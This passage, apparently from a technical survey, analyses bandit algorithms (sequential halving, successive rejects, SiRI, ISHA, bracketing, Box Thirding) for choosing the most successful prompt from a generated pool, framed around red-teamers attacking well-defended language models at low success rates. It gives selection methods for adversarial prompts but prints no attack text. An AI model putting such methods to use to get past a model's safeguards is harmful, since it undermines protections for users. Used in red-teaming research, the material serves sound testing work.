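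The difference comes from how the proofs count mistakes. Successive rejects loses the best candidate in phase k only if every other remaining candidate scores at least as well, and these always include at least one of the k weakest in the pool. That candidate could be any of the k, so the proof adds k error terms for phase k, or n(n − 1)/2 over all phases. Sequential halving loses the best candidate only if about half of the survivors outscore it in the same round. Some of those may be nearly as good, so the proof sets aside the best quarter of the survivors. At least a third of the rest must then have outscored the best candidate, which is unlikely if they are much weaker. This gives the factor of 3, and adding up the rounds gives log₂ n.

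The bounds greatly overestimate the error probability. For the pool with three close rivals, the bound for successive rejects doesn't fall to 5% until about 46,000 evaluations, and the bound for sequential halving doesn't until about 289,000. A direct calculation for 3,840 evaluations gives an error probability of about 22% for uniform allocation and about 3% for sequential halving. Nearly all of that 3% comes from the first round, where the best candidate has a 2.8% chance of failing all ten evaluations.

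The bounds also don't account for the low variance of results when successes are rare. Audibert and colleagues left open how to include variance in a measure of difficulty.

### When uniform allocation wins

The first round is a much bigger problem at the success rates red-teamers see. The highest rate Franco measured for an attack family was 8.75% of attempts. Suppose one of the 64 candidates has p = 0.0875 and the rest never work. In the first round of sequential halving, the working candidate fails all ten evaluations 40% of the time, which leaves all 64 tied at zero, and the tester drops half of them at random. Over all six rounds, sequential halving loses the working candidate about 22% of the time. Successive rejects loses it about 10% of the time. Uniform allocation gives it 60 evaluations and misses it only 0.4% of the time.

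This is consistent with the theory. All the gaps in this pool are equal, so H and H₂ give no reason to expect adaptive rules to do better, and the bounds are far too loose to be informative at this budget. But before using the standard schedule, a tester should check whether a good candidate, at plausible success rates, would often score zero in the first round. If so, the tester should lengthen that round or wait to drop tied candidates until at least one candidate has succeeded.

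### The cost of not knowing the difficulty

There is a limit to how much a cleverer rule could improve on successive rejects or sequential halving. Audibert and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error that applies even if the tester knows the exact list of success probabilities but not which candidate has which. For any rule, some assignment of the probabilities to the candidates makes the error at least about exp(−5T/(m(1 − m)H₂)) when T is large, where m is a number such that every success probability lies between m and 1 − m.

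That left a gap of a factor of log n in the exponent between what the rules achieved and what seemed possible. Many researchers expected that a better rule would close it and bring the error down to about exp(−T/H). Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that no such rule exists. For any rule, there is at least one problem on which the probability of error is at least

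(1/6) × exp(−400 × T/(H × log n))

A tester who does not know H in advance may therefore need a budget larger by a factor of order log n, which is about 4 for 64 candidates. UCB-E can avoid this increase if the tester knows an upper bound on H that is close to the true value.

The penalty applies only when the budget is fixed. For small δ, a tester who can continue until the evidence is strong enough needs about H × log(1/δ) evaluations to be right with probability 1 − δ, whether or not H is known. This tester can run more evaluations if the pool turns out to be hard, while a tester with a fixed budget has to commit evaluations before learning how hard the pool is.

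Successive rejects has an error of order exp(−T/(H₂ × log n)). This is optimal apart from constants on the hardest problems, where H₂ is about as large as H because many candidates are close to the best. But the proof of the lower bound covers only very large budgets, from about 54 million evaluations for 64 candidates. The bound therefore shows which rates are possible in principle but gives no error figure for a budget of 3,840.

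### Settling for a good candidate

These bounds all concern the chance of identifying the single best candidate, which often takes more evaluations than it is worth. If the two best candidates have p = 0.300 and p = 0.299, telling them apart takes several hundred thousand evaluations, and picking the wrong one lowers p by only 0.001. Generators often produce prompts that differ by a few words, so near ties are likely.

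Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, analysed how often sequential halving returns an ε-good candidate, meaning one whose success probability is within ε of the best. Write g(ε) for the number of ε-good candidates in the pool. The new measure of difficulty is

H₂(ε) = (1/g(ε/2)) × largest value of i/Δᵢ² among candidates that are not ε-good

and the probability of returning a candidate that is not ε-good is at most about exp(−T/H₂(ε)), ignoring constants and logarithms of n. The bound applies once T exceeds roughly the "largest value" in the formula.

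Suppose the best of 64 candidates has p = 0.30, fifteen have p = 0.27 and the other 48 have p = 0.05. Finding the very best is hard, with H₂ = 16/0.03², or about 17,800. But with ε = 0.1, all sixteen strong candidates are acceptable, and H₂(ε) is 1,024/16 = 64. If the pool had one strong candidate and 63 weak ones, H₂(ε) would be 1,024. By this measure, sixteen strong candidates make the task sixteen times easier than one does, because sequential halving fails only if it eliminates all of them, which takes more than one unlucky run of results.

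Sequential halving does not require the tester to choose ε or guess how many good candidates there are, and its guarantee holds for every ε at once. Earlier methods that benefited from having many good candidates needed such numbers as inputs.

In some pools, the difficulty does not grow with the number of candidates. Zhao and colleagues show that when the gaps follow the curve Δᵢ = (i/n)^α with α above 0.5, H₂(ε) is below 4/ε² for any n. A larger pool has more bad candidates to rule out, but it also has proportionally more good ones. They found that such a curve fitted the top 150 entries in a *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest. A pool in which nearly every prompt has p = 0 does not follow such a curve.

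Averaging over all values of ε gives a bound of order √(n/T), again ignoring logarithms, on simple regret, the expected shortfall of the chosen candidate. Uniform allocation achieves about the same rate in the worst case, so dropping candidates early helps when the pool is uneven but barely improves the worst-case guarantee.

ε needs to be smaller when success rates are low. If the best candidate has p = 0.08, every candidate is within 0.1 of the best, including those that never work. A useful ε here might be 0.02, but the worst-case budget grows like n/ε², so it would be 25 times larger than for ε = 0.1.

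### Why the guarantees do not certify the chosen prompt

The bounds for sequential halving don't let a tester claim with 95% confidence that the selected prompt is ε-good, because they depend on the unknown gaps between candidates. They show that the procedure works well on an easy pool, but the tester can't use them to determine whether this pool was easy. The bounds are also relative to the pool, so even if the selected prompt is the best of 64, it could work 30% of the time or only 1%.

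*The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) distinguishes finding a good option from verifying that it is good. Its example is a row of n hidden values that starts with ones and switches to zeros at some point. A player who knows this pattern can find the switch by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining values, which takes log₂ n checks (10 for a row of 1,024). A player who only suspects the pattern can find the switch with the same 10 checks, but would have to check all 1,024 values to be sure. Similarly, sequential halving can find a good prompt long before there is enough data to prove that it is good.

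A worst-case guarantee does not depend on the gaps between candidates, so it could serve as a certificate, but it requires many evaluations. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that uniform allocation returns a candidate within 0.1 of the best of 64 after about 1,430 evaluations of each. That is about 92,000 evaluations in total, or 24 times the budget in the example.

Fixed-confidence rules, which keep sampling until they can certify a winner, need fewer evaluations on an easy pool than in the worst case, but they may exceed any budget. *Fixing the Loose Brake* (2024) shows that two well-known fixed-confidence rules, successive elimination and KL-LUCB, have a constant probability of never stopping. It proposes running sequential halving repeatedly with growing budgets, which makes very long runs exponentially unlikely.

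The success rates measured during selection are biased, so they can't replace a certificate either. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that under sequential halving each candidate's observed average is, over many runs, too low. A candidate that does badly by chance in an early round is dropped and keeps its low average, while one that does well by chance is evaluated further, which pulls its average back toward its true rate. To learn how well the chosen prompt works, the tester has to set aside some of the budget for fresh evaluations.

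### Tests on ordinary prompts

Researchers have tested these rules on real language models, using prompts meant to get correct or useful answers on everyday tasks such as classifying statements or summarising news. The tests did not include adversarial prompts.

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a language model criticises a prompt's mistakes and rewrites it. The system keeps the four best prompts after each round, and the paper compares five ways of choosing them. The prompts were instructions to a classifier, which had to recognise jailbreak attempts in one task and false statements in the other, called Liar. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

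| Rule | Jailbreak detection, 25 evaluations per prompt | Jailbreak detection, 50 per prompt | Liar, 25 per prompt | Liar, 50 per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| UCB | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| UCB-E | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Successive rejects | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Sequential halving | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Every adaptive rule beat uniform allocation. The UCB rules usually beat the elimination rules and never did worse, although Pryzant and colleagues had expected the opposite based on the theory. They suggest that UCB may balance exploration and exploitation better in practice, and they had set its exploration parameter fairly high. The task also differed from the one in the theory, because the system kept four prompts and then rewrote them. The differences among the adaptive rules are small for an average of three trials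 on 150 test items. Sequential halving also scored lower with twice the budget, which is probably noise.

Shi and colleagues ran a larger comparison with TRIPLE, their framework for choosing prompts. The framework includes sequential halving and a newer rule, continuously reject, which can drop a prompt after any evaluation instead of waiting for the end of a phase. With 30 prompts and 150 evaluations, sequential halving improved average accuracy over uniform allocation by 15% on both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and continuously reject improved it by 12% on GPT-3.5 and 16% on Llama 2. The advantage over UCB was only 3% to 7%.

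At this budget, sequential halving runs five rounds of 30 evaluations, so it has to drop the first 15 prompts after testing each only once. This can work if a good prompt succeeds 80% of the time and a poor one 40%, but the first cut is almost random if the best prompt succeeds 5% of the time. Shi and colleagues drew their main figures from 12 of 47 tasks, leaving out those on which all the prompts scored close to zero or close to perfect. Tasks with scores near zero are the closest match to a well-defended target, so the reported gains may not carry over to one.

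The gains also shrank as the budget grew. On GPT-3.5, continuously reject was 9.7% better than uniform allocation with 10 evaluations per prompt. With 30 per prompt, all the methods did about equally well, since even uniform allocation could find the best prompt.

Two other versions of TRIPLE share information between similar prompts by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. TRIPLE-CLST groups the prompts into clusters, spends part of the budget finding the best cluster and then searches within it. TRIPLE-GSE follows the rounds of sequential halving, but it trains a model to predict each prompt's score from its embedding and drops the prompts with the lowest predicted scores. With 10 evaluations per prompt, TRIPLE-CLST beat uniform allocation by 13.5% and TRIPLE-GSE beat it by 17.4%. With 20 per prompt, the advantage was about 8% for both. Both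 can also run when there are more prompts than evaluations. They depend on similar prompts having similar scores, which Shi and colleagues observed within their clusters.

### More than one objective

A tester may care about more than the success rate. For example, a red-teamer might want the prompt that succeeds most often among those whose responses reach a certain severity. *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies two problems of this kind, again with ordinary prompts.

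The GENSEC algorithm looks for the prompt with the highest main score among those that meet a minimum on a second score. It works in rounds, like successive rejects or sequential halving. At the end of each round, it lists the prompts that appear to meet the minimum, ranked by main score, followed by the rest, ranked by second score. It then drops the prompts at the bottom of the list.

Li and colleagues prove an error bound for the case in which both scores are linear functions of d numerical features of the prompt. The probability of missing the best acceptable prompt is at most

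48 log₂ n × exp(−c × T/(d × H × log₂ n))

where c is a constant, log₂ n is rounded up and H is now the largest value of 1/Δ². The gap Δ also has a new meaning. A prompt is easy to rule out if it falls well short of the minimum or is much worse on the main score, but no gap can exceed the margin by which the best prompt itself meets the minimum. If that margin is thin, the problem is hard however bad the other prompts are. The number of prompts enters only through log₂ n, because every evaluation helps to estimate the same linear function. The saving disappears if the features do not predict the scores.

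The experiments used pools of 30, 50 and 100 prompts for summarising news articles, with 3 to 10 evaluations per prompt. The main score was overlap with a reference summary, and the second was brevity. A chosen prompt scored zero if it missed the brevity requirement by more than 10%. In the two most favourable combinations of dataset and model, GENSEC reached over 80% and over 90% of the best acceptable prompt's score, while uniform allocation reached 20% to 50%. With 100 prompts in one of these combinations, uniform allocation scored 0.021 at 3 evaluations per prompt and 0.044 at 10, compared with 0.134 and 0.143 for the simplest version of GENSEC. More evaluations helped uniform allocation so little that its low scores may be due more to how it handled the brevity requirement than to how it spread the budget.

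GenPSI, the second algorithm, has no minimum to meet and looks for the Pareto set, the prompts that no other prompt beats on one score without losing on another. Li and colleagues measured success by hypervolume, the area of score combinations that the chosen set matches or exceeds. With 100 prompts and 8 to 10 evaluations each, GenPSI recovered about 90% of the hypervolume of the true Pareto set, compared with a little over 80% for uniform allocation. In one experiment with 3 evaluations per prompt, the version that treats prompts independently did no better than uniform allocation (0.150 against 0.152), while the version that uses embeddings reached 0.163.

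## What can be done when there are more candidates than evaluations?

Sequential halving begins by evaluating every candidate at least once. This soon becomes impossible when prompts take little compute to generate. Zhao and colleagues call it the data-poor regime when the budget T is smaller than the number of candidates n. The tester must then decide how many candidates to consider before deciding how to divide the evaluations among them.

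If 1% of a generator's prompts are strong, a tester needs to draw 299 for a 95% chance of including at least one, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. A budget of 1,000 evaluations then allows about three per prompt, too few to distinguish strong prompts from weak ones reliably. If strong prompts succeed 40% of the time and the others 2%, a strong prompt fails all three evaluations 22% of the time, and about 17 weak prompts succeed at least once. A tester who keeps the prompt with the most successes, choosing at random among ties, selects a strong one only about 60% of the time. Drawing fewer prompts would leave more evaluations for each but raise the risk that none is strong.

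The best compromise depends on the reservoir distribution. Most of the theory assumes that this distribution has one of two simple shapes. The next section is about whether the distributions from real generators have either shape.

### Strong prompts and weak prompts

In the simplest model, a share q of the candidates succeed with probability θ₁ and the rest with a lower probability θ₀. Theorists call this the most biased coin problem, after a bag of coins in which a few are weighted towards heads. The tester wants to find a strong candidate with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few evaluations as possible. The running example has q = 0.01, θ₀ = 0.02, θ₁ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, so the gap Δ = θ₁ − θ₀ is 0.38.

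In fixed testing, the tester draws candidates one at a time, gives each the same number of evaluations, and accepts the first that does well enough. In the example, among such rules that are right at least 95% of the time, the one that needs the fewest evaluations on average accepts the first candidate with three or more successes in seven evaluations. A direct calculation puts that average at about 1,150.

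Adaptive testing lets the tester give up on a candidate early. Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012), in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips*, found the best possible adaptive rule for a tester who knows q, θ₀ and θ₁. The tester keeps a likelihood ratio for each candidate, which measures how much better its results fit a strong prompt than a weak one. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by θ₁/θ₀, which is 20 in the example, and each failure multiplies it by (1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀), or 0.61. The tester always evaluates the candidate with the highest ratio and stops when one reaches

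(1 − q)(1 − δ)/(qδ)

which is 1,881 in the example. At that point the candidate is strong with probability at least 95%.

The tester drops a new candidate as soon as it fails its first evaluation, because its ratio falls to 0.61 and an untried candidate has a ratio of 1. If the first evaluation succeeds, the ratio rises to 20, and it then takes seven failures in a row to bring it back below 1. Three successes with no more than two failures are enough for a candidate to be selected. This rule uses about 300 evaluations on average, roughly a quarter as many as fixed testing, and the prompt it selects is strong about 98% of the time. It also drops 61% of the strong candidates it tests, which is acceptable when most replacements can be tried and dropped with a single evaluation. With a hard limit of 1,000 evaluations, the rule would return a strong prompt about 95% of the time, compared with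 60% for testing 299 prompts three times each.

The rule is fast because weak prompts rarely succeed. If θ₀ were 0.2 instead of 0.02, each success would only double the ratio, and even with no failures the rule would need 11 successes to reach a decision.

### What it costs not to know the parameters

A tester rarely knows q, θ₀ or θ₁ in advance. *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (Jamieson, Haas and Recht, 2016) works out how many more evaluations a tester needs without knowing them. The table lists the paper's upper bounds on the average number of evaluations, without constant factors, and the value of each formula in the running example.

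| Testing | What the tester knows | Growth of the cost | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | q, θ₀ and θ₁ | log(1/(qδ)) / (qΔ²) | 5,300 |
| Adaptive | q, θ₀ and θ₁ | (1/q + log(1/(qδ))) / Δ² | 750 |
| Adaptive | q | log(log(1/Δ²)/δ) / (qΔ²) | 2,500 |
| Adaptive | Δ | log(log(1/q)/δ) / (qΔ²) | 3,100 |
| Adaptive | nothing | log(1/(qΔ²)) × log(log(1/(qΔ²))/δ) / (qΔ²) | 22,000 |

All five formulas contain 1/(qΔ²), which is about 690 here. The tester has to go through about 1/q candidates to reach a strong one, and telling the two levels apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² evaluations. Fixed testing needs more evaluations by a factor that grows like log(1/q), because each weak candidate must be evaluated enough times to keep false alarms rare among the hundred or so that precede a strong one. Adaptive testing needs that much evidence only for the few candidates that look promising.

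The missing constants matter too much for these values to serve as forecasts. For fixed testing with known parameters, Jamieson and colleagues give an explicit recipe that tests up to 369 candidates with 143 evaluations each, and their bound on the average number of evaluations is about 24,200. Chandrasekaran and Karp's bound for the optimal adaptive rule is higher, at about 47,200, although the rule needs only about 300. (Jamieson and colleagues quote the second bound in a form that is four times too small, because Chandrasekaran and Karp use ε for half the gap rather than the whole gap.) Both proofs rely on inequalities that do not account for how little the results of a 2% candidate vary.

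A tester who doesn't know the parameters can start with optimistic guesses about q and Δ, use them to look for a strong candidate, and move to more pessimistic guesses if none turns up. When both are unknown, Jamieson and colleagues have the tester try several pairs of guesses at each level of effort, from many candidates tested lightly to a few tested thoroughly. The weak success rate is the easiest to estimate. Because nearly all candidates are weak, the procedure uses the lowest observed rate among five candidates.

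Fixed testing is much worse at handling unknown parameters. With one evaluation per candidate, the running example produces successes 2.38% of the time, and so does a generator whose prompts all have p = 0.0238. Single evaluations therefore can't distinguish a pool with a few strong prompts from a pool with none, however many candidates the tester tries. Repeated evaluations can, but the tester has to choose how many to run without knowing Δ. Jamieson and colleagues prove that, when the two levels are close together and the number of repetitions is too small, the number of evaluations needed grows with the square of 1/(qΔ²). Their result does not cover the running example, where 0.02 and 0.4 are far apart. It would apply to levels such as 0.20 and 0.22, for which 1/(qΔ²) is 250,000 before squaring at q = 0.01.

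### A continuous range of quality

In the second model, Carpentier and Valko assume that success probabilities have an upper limit p*, instead of dividing candidates sharply into strong and weak. They also assume that the chance of drawing a candidate within ε of p* is roughly ε^β when ε is small. The larger the reservoir exponent β, the scarcer the best candidates. If success probabilities are spread evenly up to p*, then β = 1, and halving ε halves the share of candidates within ε of p*. With β = 5, halving ε divides that share by 32.

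An informal argument shows how many candidates to draw. Among n draws, the best one typically has a gap of about n^(−1/β) to p*, since this is the distance within which the tester expects to find one candidate. About n × Δ^β of the draws have a gap of around Δ, and each takes about 1/Δ² evaluations to rule out, so this group costs about

n × Δ^(β − 2)

evaluations in total.

For β above 2, this expression is largest when Δ is large. Most of the evaluations go to poor candidates, which are numerous but need only a few evaluations each, and the total number of evaluations is about n. The tester can therefore draw almost as many candidates as the budget has evaluations, and the best of them has a gap of about T^(−1/β).

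For β below 2, the expression is largest when Δ is small. Good candidates are common, and the tester uses most of the budget to separate those near the top. Putting Δ = n^(−1/β) into the formula gives a total of n^(2/β) evaluations, so a budget of T is enough for about T^(β/2) candidates. The best of these has a gap of about T^(−1/2). Drawing more candidates would not help, because even if all T evaluations went to a single candidate, its success probability could not be estimated to within much less than 1/√T.

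In both cases, the tester should draw about T^(min(β, 2)/2) candidates, up to logarithmic factors. When β = 2, the candidates at each distance from the top need about the same total number of evaluations, which adds another logarithmic factor.

| β | Candidates to draw when T = 1,000 | Regret when T = 1,000 | Increase in T needed to halve the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.03 | 4 times |
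| 2 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 4 times |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 8 times |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 32 times |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms. Regret here means the shortfall from p*, the best rate the generator could ever produce. A shortfall of 0.03 is minor if p* is 0.6, but it is about a third of p* if p* is 0.0875, the highest average rate in Franco's study.

Carpentier and Valko turned the argument into an algorithm, SiRI (Simple Regret for Infinitely many arms). It draws the recommended number of candidates and evaluates each once. At each later step, it picks the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound, doubles its number of evaluations, and updates the bound. When the budget runs out, it returns the most-evaluated candidate. SiRI's regret falls as T^(−1/2) for β below 2 and as about T^(−1/β) for β above 2. Carpentier and Valko also prove that no algorithm can do better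 on every reservoir with a given β, except by a constant factor when β is below 2 and by logarithmic factors otherwise.

Algorithms that try to maximize their total reward while they learn should draw fewer candidates, because each poor candidate reduces that total. For these algorithms, the change between the two cases comes at β = 1 instead of β = 2. In simulations, one of them did well at β = 1 but much worse than SiRI at β = 3. A red-teamer who uses such an algorithm will therefore tend to consider too few prompts.

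At realistic budgets, the formula is a poor guide to exactly how many candidates to draw. With the constant that Carpentier and Valko used in their simulations, SiRI draws 10 candidates at β = 1, 7 at β = 2 and 44 at β = 3 when T is 1,000. The dip at β = 2 comes from the formula's logarithmic factors rather than from the problem itself. These factors matter less as the budget grows, but they dominate at this budget.

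The tester also has to know β. Carpentier and Valko propose estimating it first by drawing T^(1/4) candidates, evaluating each of them T^(1/4) times and measuring what share come close to the best. This uses only √T evaluations, and in a simulation with β = 1 it did not noticeably harm the result. But with a budget of 10,000, the estimate would rest on ten candidates with ten evaluations each. The proof also doesn't cover realistic budgets, because it requires log log log T to exceed 2, which happens only when T has at least about 700 digits.

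The problem is easier when the best prompts succeed every time (p* = 1), because prompts near the top then rarely fail and their results vary little. The regret can then fall almost as fast as 1/T for β up to 1, and about as fast as T^(−1/β) for larger β. A weakly defended target might come close to this case, but a target that resists more than nine attempts in ten does not.

### Aiming for the top fraction

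A tester can avoid β altogether by asking for a candidate in the top 1% of what the generator produces, instead of one close to the unknown maximum. The number of draws this takes does not depend on the shape of the reservoir. Aziz, Anderton and colleagues (2018), in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence*, draw

(1/q) × ln(2/δ)

candidates, where q is now the top fraction that the tester has chosen to aim for. For q = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 this comes to 369. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, one of them belongs to the top fraction. The other δ/2 allows for mistakes in the testing that follows.

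The testing step uses the fixed-confidence rule KL-LUCB, which repeatedly evaluates the current leader and the candidate most likely to overtake it. It stops when their confidence intervals overlap by less than a tolerance ε. The full procedure guarantees that the chosen candidate's success probability is no more than ε below the cutoff for the top fraction.

Both q and the tolerance ε are necessary. Many candidates may score just below the edge of the top 1%, and without a tolerance, separating them from candidates just above it could take almost any number of evaluations. The tester also needs q to limit the search, because there may be almost no candidates within ε of the maximum, and a tester who insisted on finding one would have to keep drawing indefinitely.

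The guarantee's value depends on the generator, because even the best 1% of a poor generator's prompts may almost never work. If β is known, either aim can be converted into the other, because the cutoff for the top fraction q is about q^(1/β) below p*, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that constant, the distance for q = 0.01 is 0.01 when β = 1 and 0.40 when β = 5.

Like other fixed-confidence methods, this one can exceed a budget. The upper bound on the number of evaluations it needs also grows with log²(1/δ), while the lower bound grows only with log(1/δ). Aziz and colleagues attribute the extra factor of log(1/δ) to drawing and testing candidates in separate stages. Higher confidence requires more draws and more evaluations of each draw, even though the larger pool probably contains several top candidates and the tester needs only one. They suspected that a method that alternated between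 drawing and testing could avoid the extra evaluations, as the search of Jamieson and colleagues does for two-level reservoirs. Zhao and colleagues later removed the extra factor in their analysis of sequential halving, for a tester who does not need proof that the chosen candidate is good.

### Dropping half after one evaluation

The methods so far require the tester to know something about the reservoir, estimate it or choose a target fraction. Aziz, Jamieson and Aslam (2018), in *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs*, found that ordinary sequential halving works without any of this if the tester starts with as many candidates as the budget allows. Their version, ISHA, limits the number of candidates n so that n × log₂ n is at most the budget T. The first round evaluates each candidate once and discards half. A budget of 1,000 allows 128 candidates in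 seven rounds, using 896 evaluations.

A single evaluation gives very little information about a candidate, so ISHA eliminates many good candidates in the first round. It still works because the surviving group improves on average. In the two-level example, a strong prompt succeeds on its first evaluation 40% of the time and then almost certainly survives. If it fails, it ties with more than a hundred others and has about an even chance of surviving. Its overall chance of surviving is therefore 69%, compared with 50% for the average prompt, so the expected share of strong prompts rises from 1% to 1.4%. The next three rounds raise it to about 2%, 4% and 8%.

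Aziz, Jamieson and Aslam prove that, up to logarithmic factors, ISHA needs a budget of

1/ε² + (1/share of ε-good candidates) × (average of 1/Δ² over all draws, counting ε-good ones as zero)

to return a candidate within ε of the top. The formula holds for any reservoir. For the two-level model it gives the familiar 1/(qΔ²), and for the continuous model it gives 1/ε² + 1/ε^β, which agrees with the rates for SiRI. They also prove a lower bound of nearly the same form, though only for strategies that never return to a candidate after leaving it.

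In simulations, using the largest possible number of candidates worked at least as well as using any smaller number on every reservoir tested. ISHA was one of only two methods that performed consistently well across the reservoirs, ahead of several designed for a particular reservoir. However, these artificial reservoirs had moderate success probabilities, which either ranged from 0.25 to 0.75 or took two values, one on each side of 0.5.

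When most prompts almost never work, the logarithm in n × log₂ n hurts ISHA by limiting how many candidates it can try. With 1,000 evaluations in the running example, ISHA returns a strong prompt only about 48% of the time. There is a 28% chance that its 128 candidates include no strong prompt, and it discards about half of the strong ones it does draw. The crude plan at the start of this section, which evaluates each of 299 prompts three times, succeeded about 60% of the time. The likelihood-ratio rule reached 95% with the same budget because it used prior knowledge of how a strong prompt performs.

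### Brackets of increasing size

Unlike ISHA, bracketing doesn't require the budget to be set in advance. It is also an "anytime" method, meaning it can give an answer whenever the tester stops. It comes from *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*, which observed that if m of the n candidates are ε-good, a random subset of about n/m probably contains one. Finding a good candidate should therefore take effort proportional to n/m rather than n, so if half the candidates are good, a handful of draws should be enough regardless of the pool's size.

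The tester does not know m, so bracketing tries many subset sizes at once. The first bracket is a random subset of two candidates, the second has four, the third has eight, and so on. New brackets open as the search continues, and each open bracket receives one evaluation in turn. Within each bracket, the original algorithm uses upper confidence bounds to decide which candidate to evaluate. It recommends the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound, a conservative estimate of the success rate, across all brackets.

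A bracket larger than n/m sometimes needs fewer evaluations. Suppose 1% of the candidates have p = 0.30, 9% have p = 0.21 and 90% have p = 0.19. With ε = 0.1, every candidate above 0.20 is acceptable, so a bracket of ten contains about one acceptable candidate. That candidate probably has p = 0.21, and distinguishing it from those at 0.19 takes on the order of 1/0.02² = 2,500 evaluations per candidate, or 25,000 in all. A bracket of 100 probably contains a candidate with p = 0.30. Because this is further from 0.19, distinguishing it takes only on the order of 83 evaluations per candidate, or 8,300 in all. An algorithm that runs brackets of every size benefits from this even when the best size is not known in advance.

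The same paper tested the idea on a *New Yorker* caption contest with 9,061 entries. Over a wide range of ε, the bracketed version of LUCB, a standard algorithm, found good captions with several orders of magnitude fewer evaluations than LUCB. LUCB needed several million evaluations to certify that a caption was within about 0.32 of the best, which is too loose to be very useful.

Zhao and colleagues replaced the confidence bounds inside each bracket with sequential halving, restarted with a doubled budget each time it finishes. They call the result bracketing sequential halving, or BSH. Unlike the original, it does not require the tester to set an error rate, and its guarantee is stronger. The probability of returning a candidate that is not ε-good is at most about

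exp(−T / max(H₂(ε/2), 1/ε²))

once T exceeds roughly H₂(ε/2), where H₂(ε) is the measure of difficulty from the previous section. The bound can hold even when T is smaller than n. When the gaps follow a curve Δᵢ = (i/n)^α with α above 0.5, which corresponds to β = 1/α below 2, BSH needs on the order of 1/ε² evaluations whatever the size of the pool. This is the T^(−1/2) rate again, now without any knowledge of β. The known bound for the original bracketing algorithm still grows in proportion to n on such pools.

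In three caption contests with 4,389 to 6,509 entries each, BSH beat the original algorithm at every error rate that Zhao and colleagues tried. After 4,000 evaluations in a contest with 5,969 captions, BSH's regret was about 0.11, compared with 0.18 for the original algorithm.

Trying every bracket size spreads the budget thinly. After 1,000 evaluations, the published schedule has opened eight brackets, the largest holding 256 candidates. But BSH can only recommend a candidate from a bracket in which sequential halving has finished at least once, and it has finished only in the brackets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. The recommendation therefore comes from at most 30 candidates. If 1% of prompts are strong, there is a 26% chance that those 30 include one. After 10,000 evaluations, the recommendation comes from at most 254 candidates. On the same schedule, the regret of 0.11 in the caption contest came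 from a choice among no more than 126 captions. This worked because reasonably funny captions are common, and it would not work for a generator that produces one useful prompt in several hundred.

### Box Thirding

*Box Thirding* (Hwang and Park, February 2026) proposes an anytime algorithm, B3, that considers many more candidates for the same budget. B3 keeps candidates in boxes of three. Each box has a level, which is the number of times its candidates have moved up, and a deferment count, which is the number of times a decision about them has been put off.

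A new candidate receives one evaluation and goes into the lowest box. When a box is full, B3 compares the three observed success rates:

- The best candidate moves up a level and receives more evaluations.
- The middle candidate receives no evaluations and moves to another box on the same level, to await comparison with other candidates that were in the middle.
- The worst candidate is out for good.

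A candidate gets 1 new evaluation at the lowest level, then 2, 3, 6, 9 and so on, with the number growing by a factor of about 1.73 per level, rounded up. Hwang and Park chose this factor because it minimises their upper bound on the error of sequential halving. B3 processes full boxes at the highest levels first and draws a new candidate only when the lowest box has room. Whenever the tester stops, B3 returns the candidate with the best observed rate in the highest box.

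A third of the candidates move up at their first comparison. Another third wait, a third of those move up at their next comparison, and so on. The total share that eventually moves up is 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. In the long run, B3 therefore removes half of the candidates at each level, as sequential halving does, but it never needs the whole pool at once. Putting off a decision also makes use of earlier results. A candidate that placed in the middle of its first box next meets two others that did the same, which is more informative than comparing it with two random newcomers and requires no extra evaluations.

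If half of the candidates move up at each level, B3 can consider roughly 190 candidates with a budget of 1,000 and roughly 1,600 with a budget of 10,000, compared with 30 and 254 for BSH. Hwang and Park describe this difference in terms of a candidate set, which contains every candidate that an algorithm could return under some possible set of results. With a budget of six, for instance, B3 evaluates four candidates but can return only the first three, because the fourth arrives too late to move up. The candidate set grows in proportion to T for B3 and for uniform allocation, but only in proportion to T/(log₂ T)² for BSH.

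This leads them to a stricter definition of having too little data. An algorithm is data-poor for ε if its candidate set is no larger than the number of candidates that are not ε-good, so the set may contain no ε-good candidate. The same budget can therefore be too small for BSH but large enough for B3.

### Two ways to fail

Hwang and Park split the probability of a bad final choice into two parts. Either the candidate set has no candidate within ε/2 of the best, or it has one but the algorithm chooses another that is more than ε/2 worse than the best in the set. If neither happens, the chosen candidate is within ε of the best. In the running example, B3's 190 candidates would include a strong prompt 85% of the time. But a strong prompt fails its only evaluation at the lowest level 60% of the time, and if the tester breaks ties at random, it then has about an even chance of moving up. So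 B3 loses about 30% of strong prompts at the lowest level alone.

For B3, the two probabilities are at most

exp(−c × T × g(ε/2)/n) for never retaining a good candidate, and

exp(−c × T × ε²/n) for misranking the retained ones,

where g(ε/2) is the number of candidates within ε/2 of the best and c stands for unspecified constants. The first bound is useful. It depends on the share of good candidates, g(ε/2)/n, and a budget several times larger than the inverse of that share makes it small.

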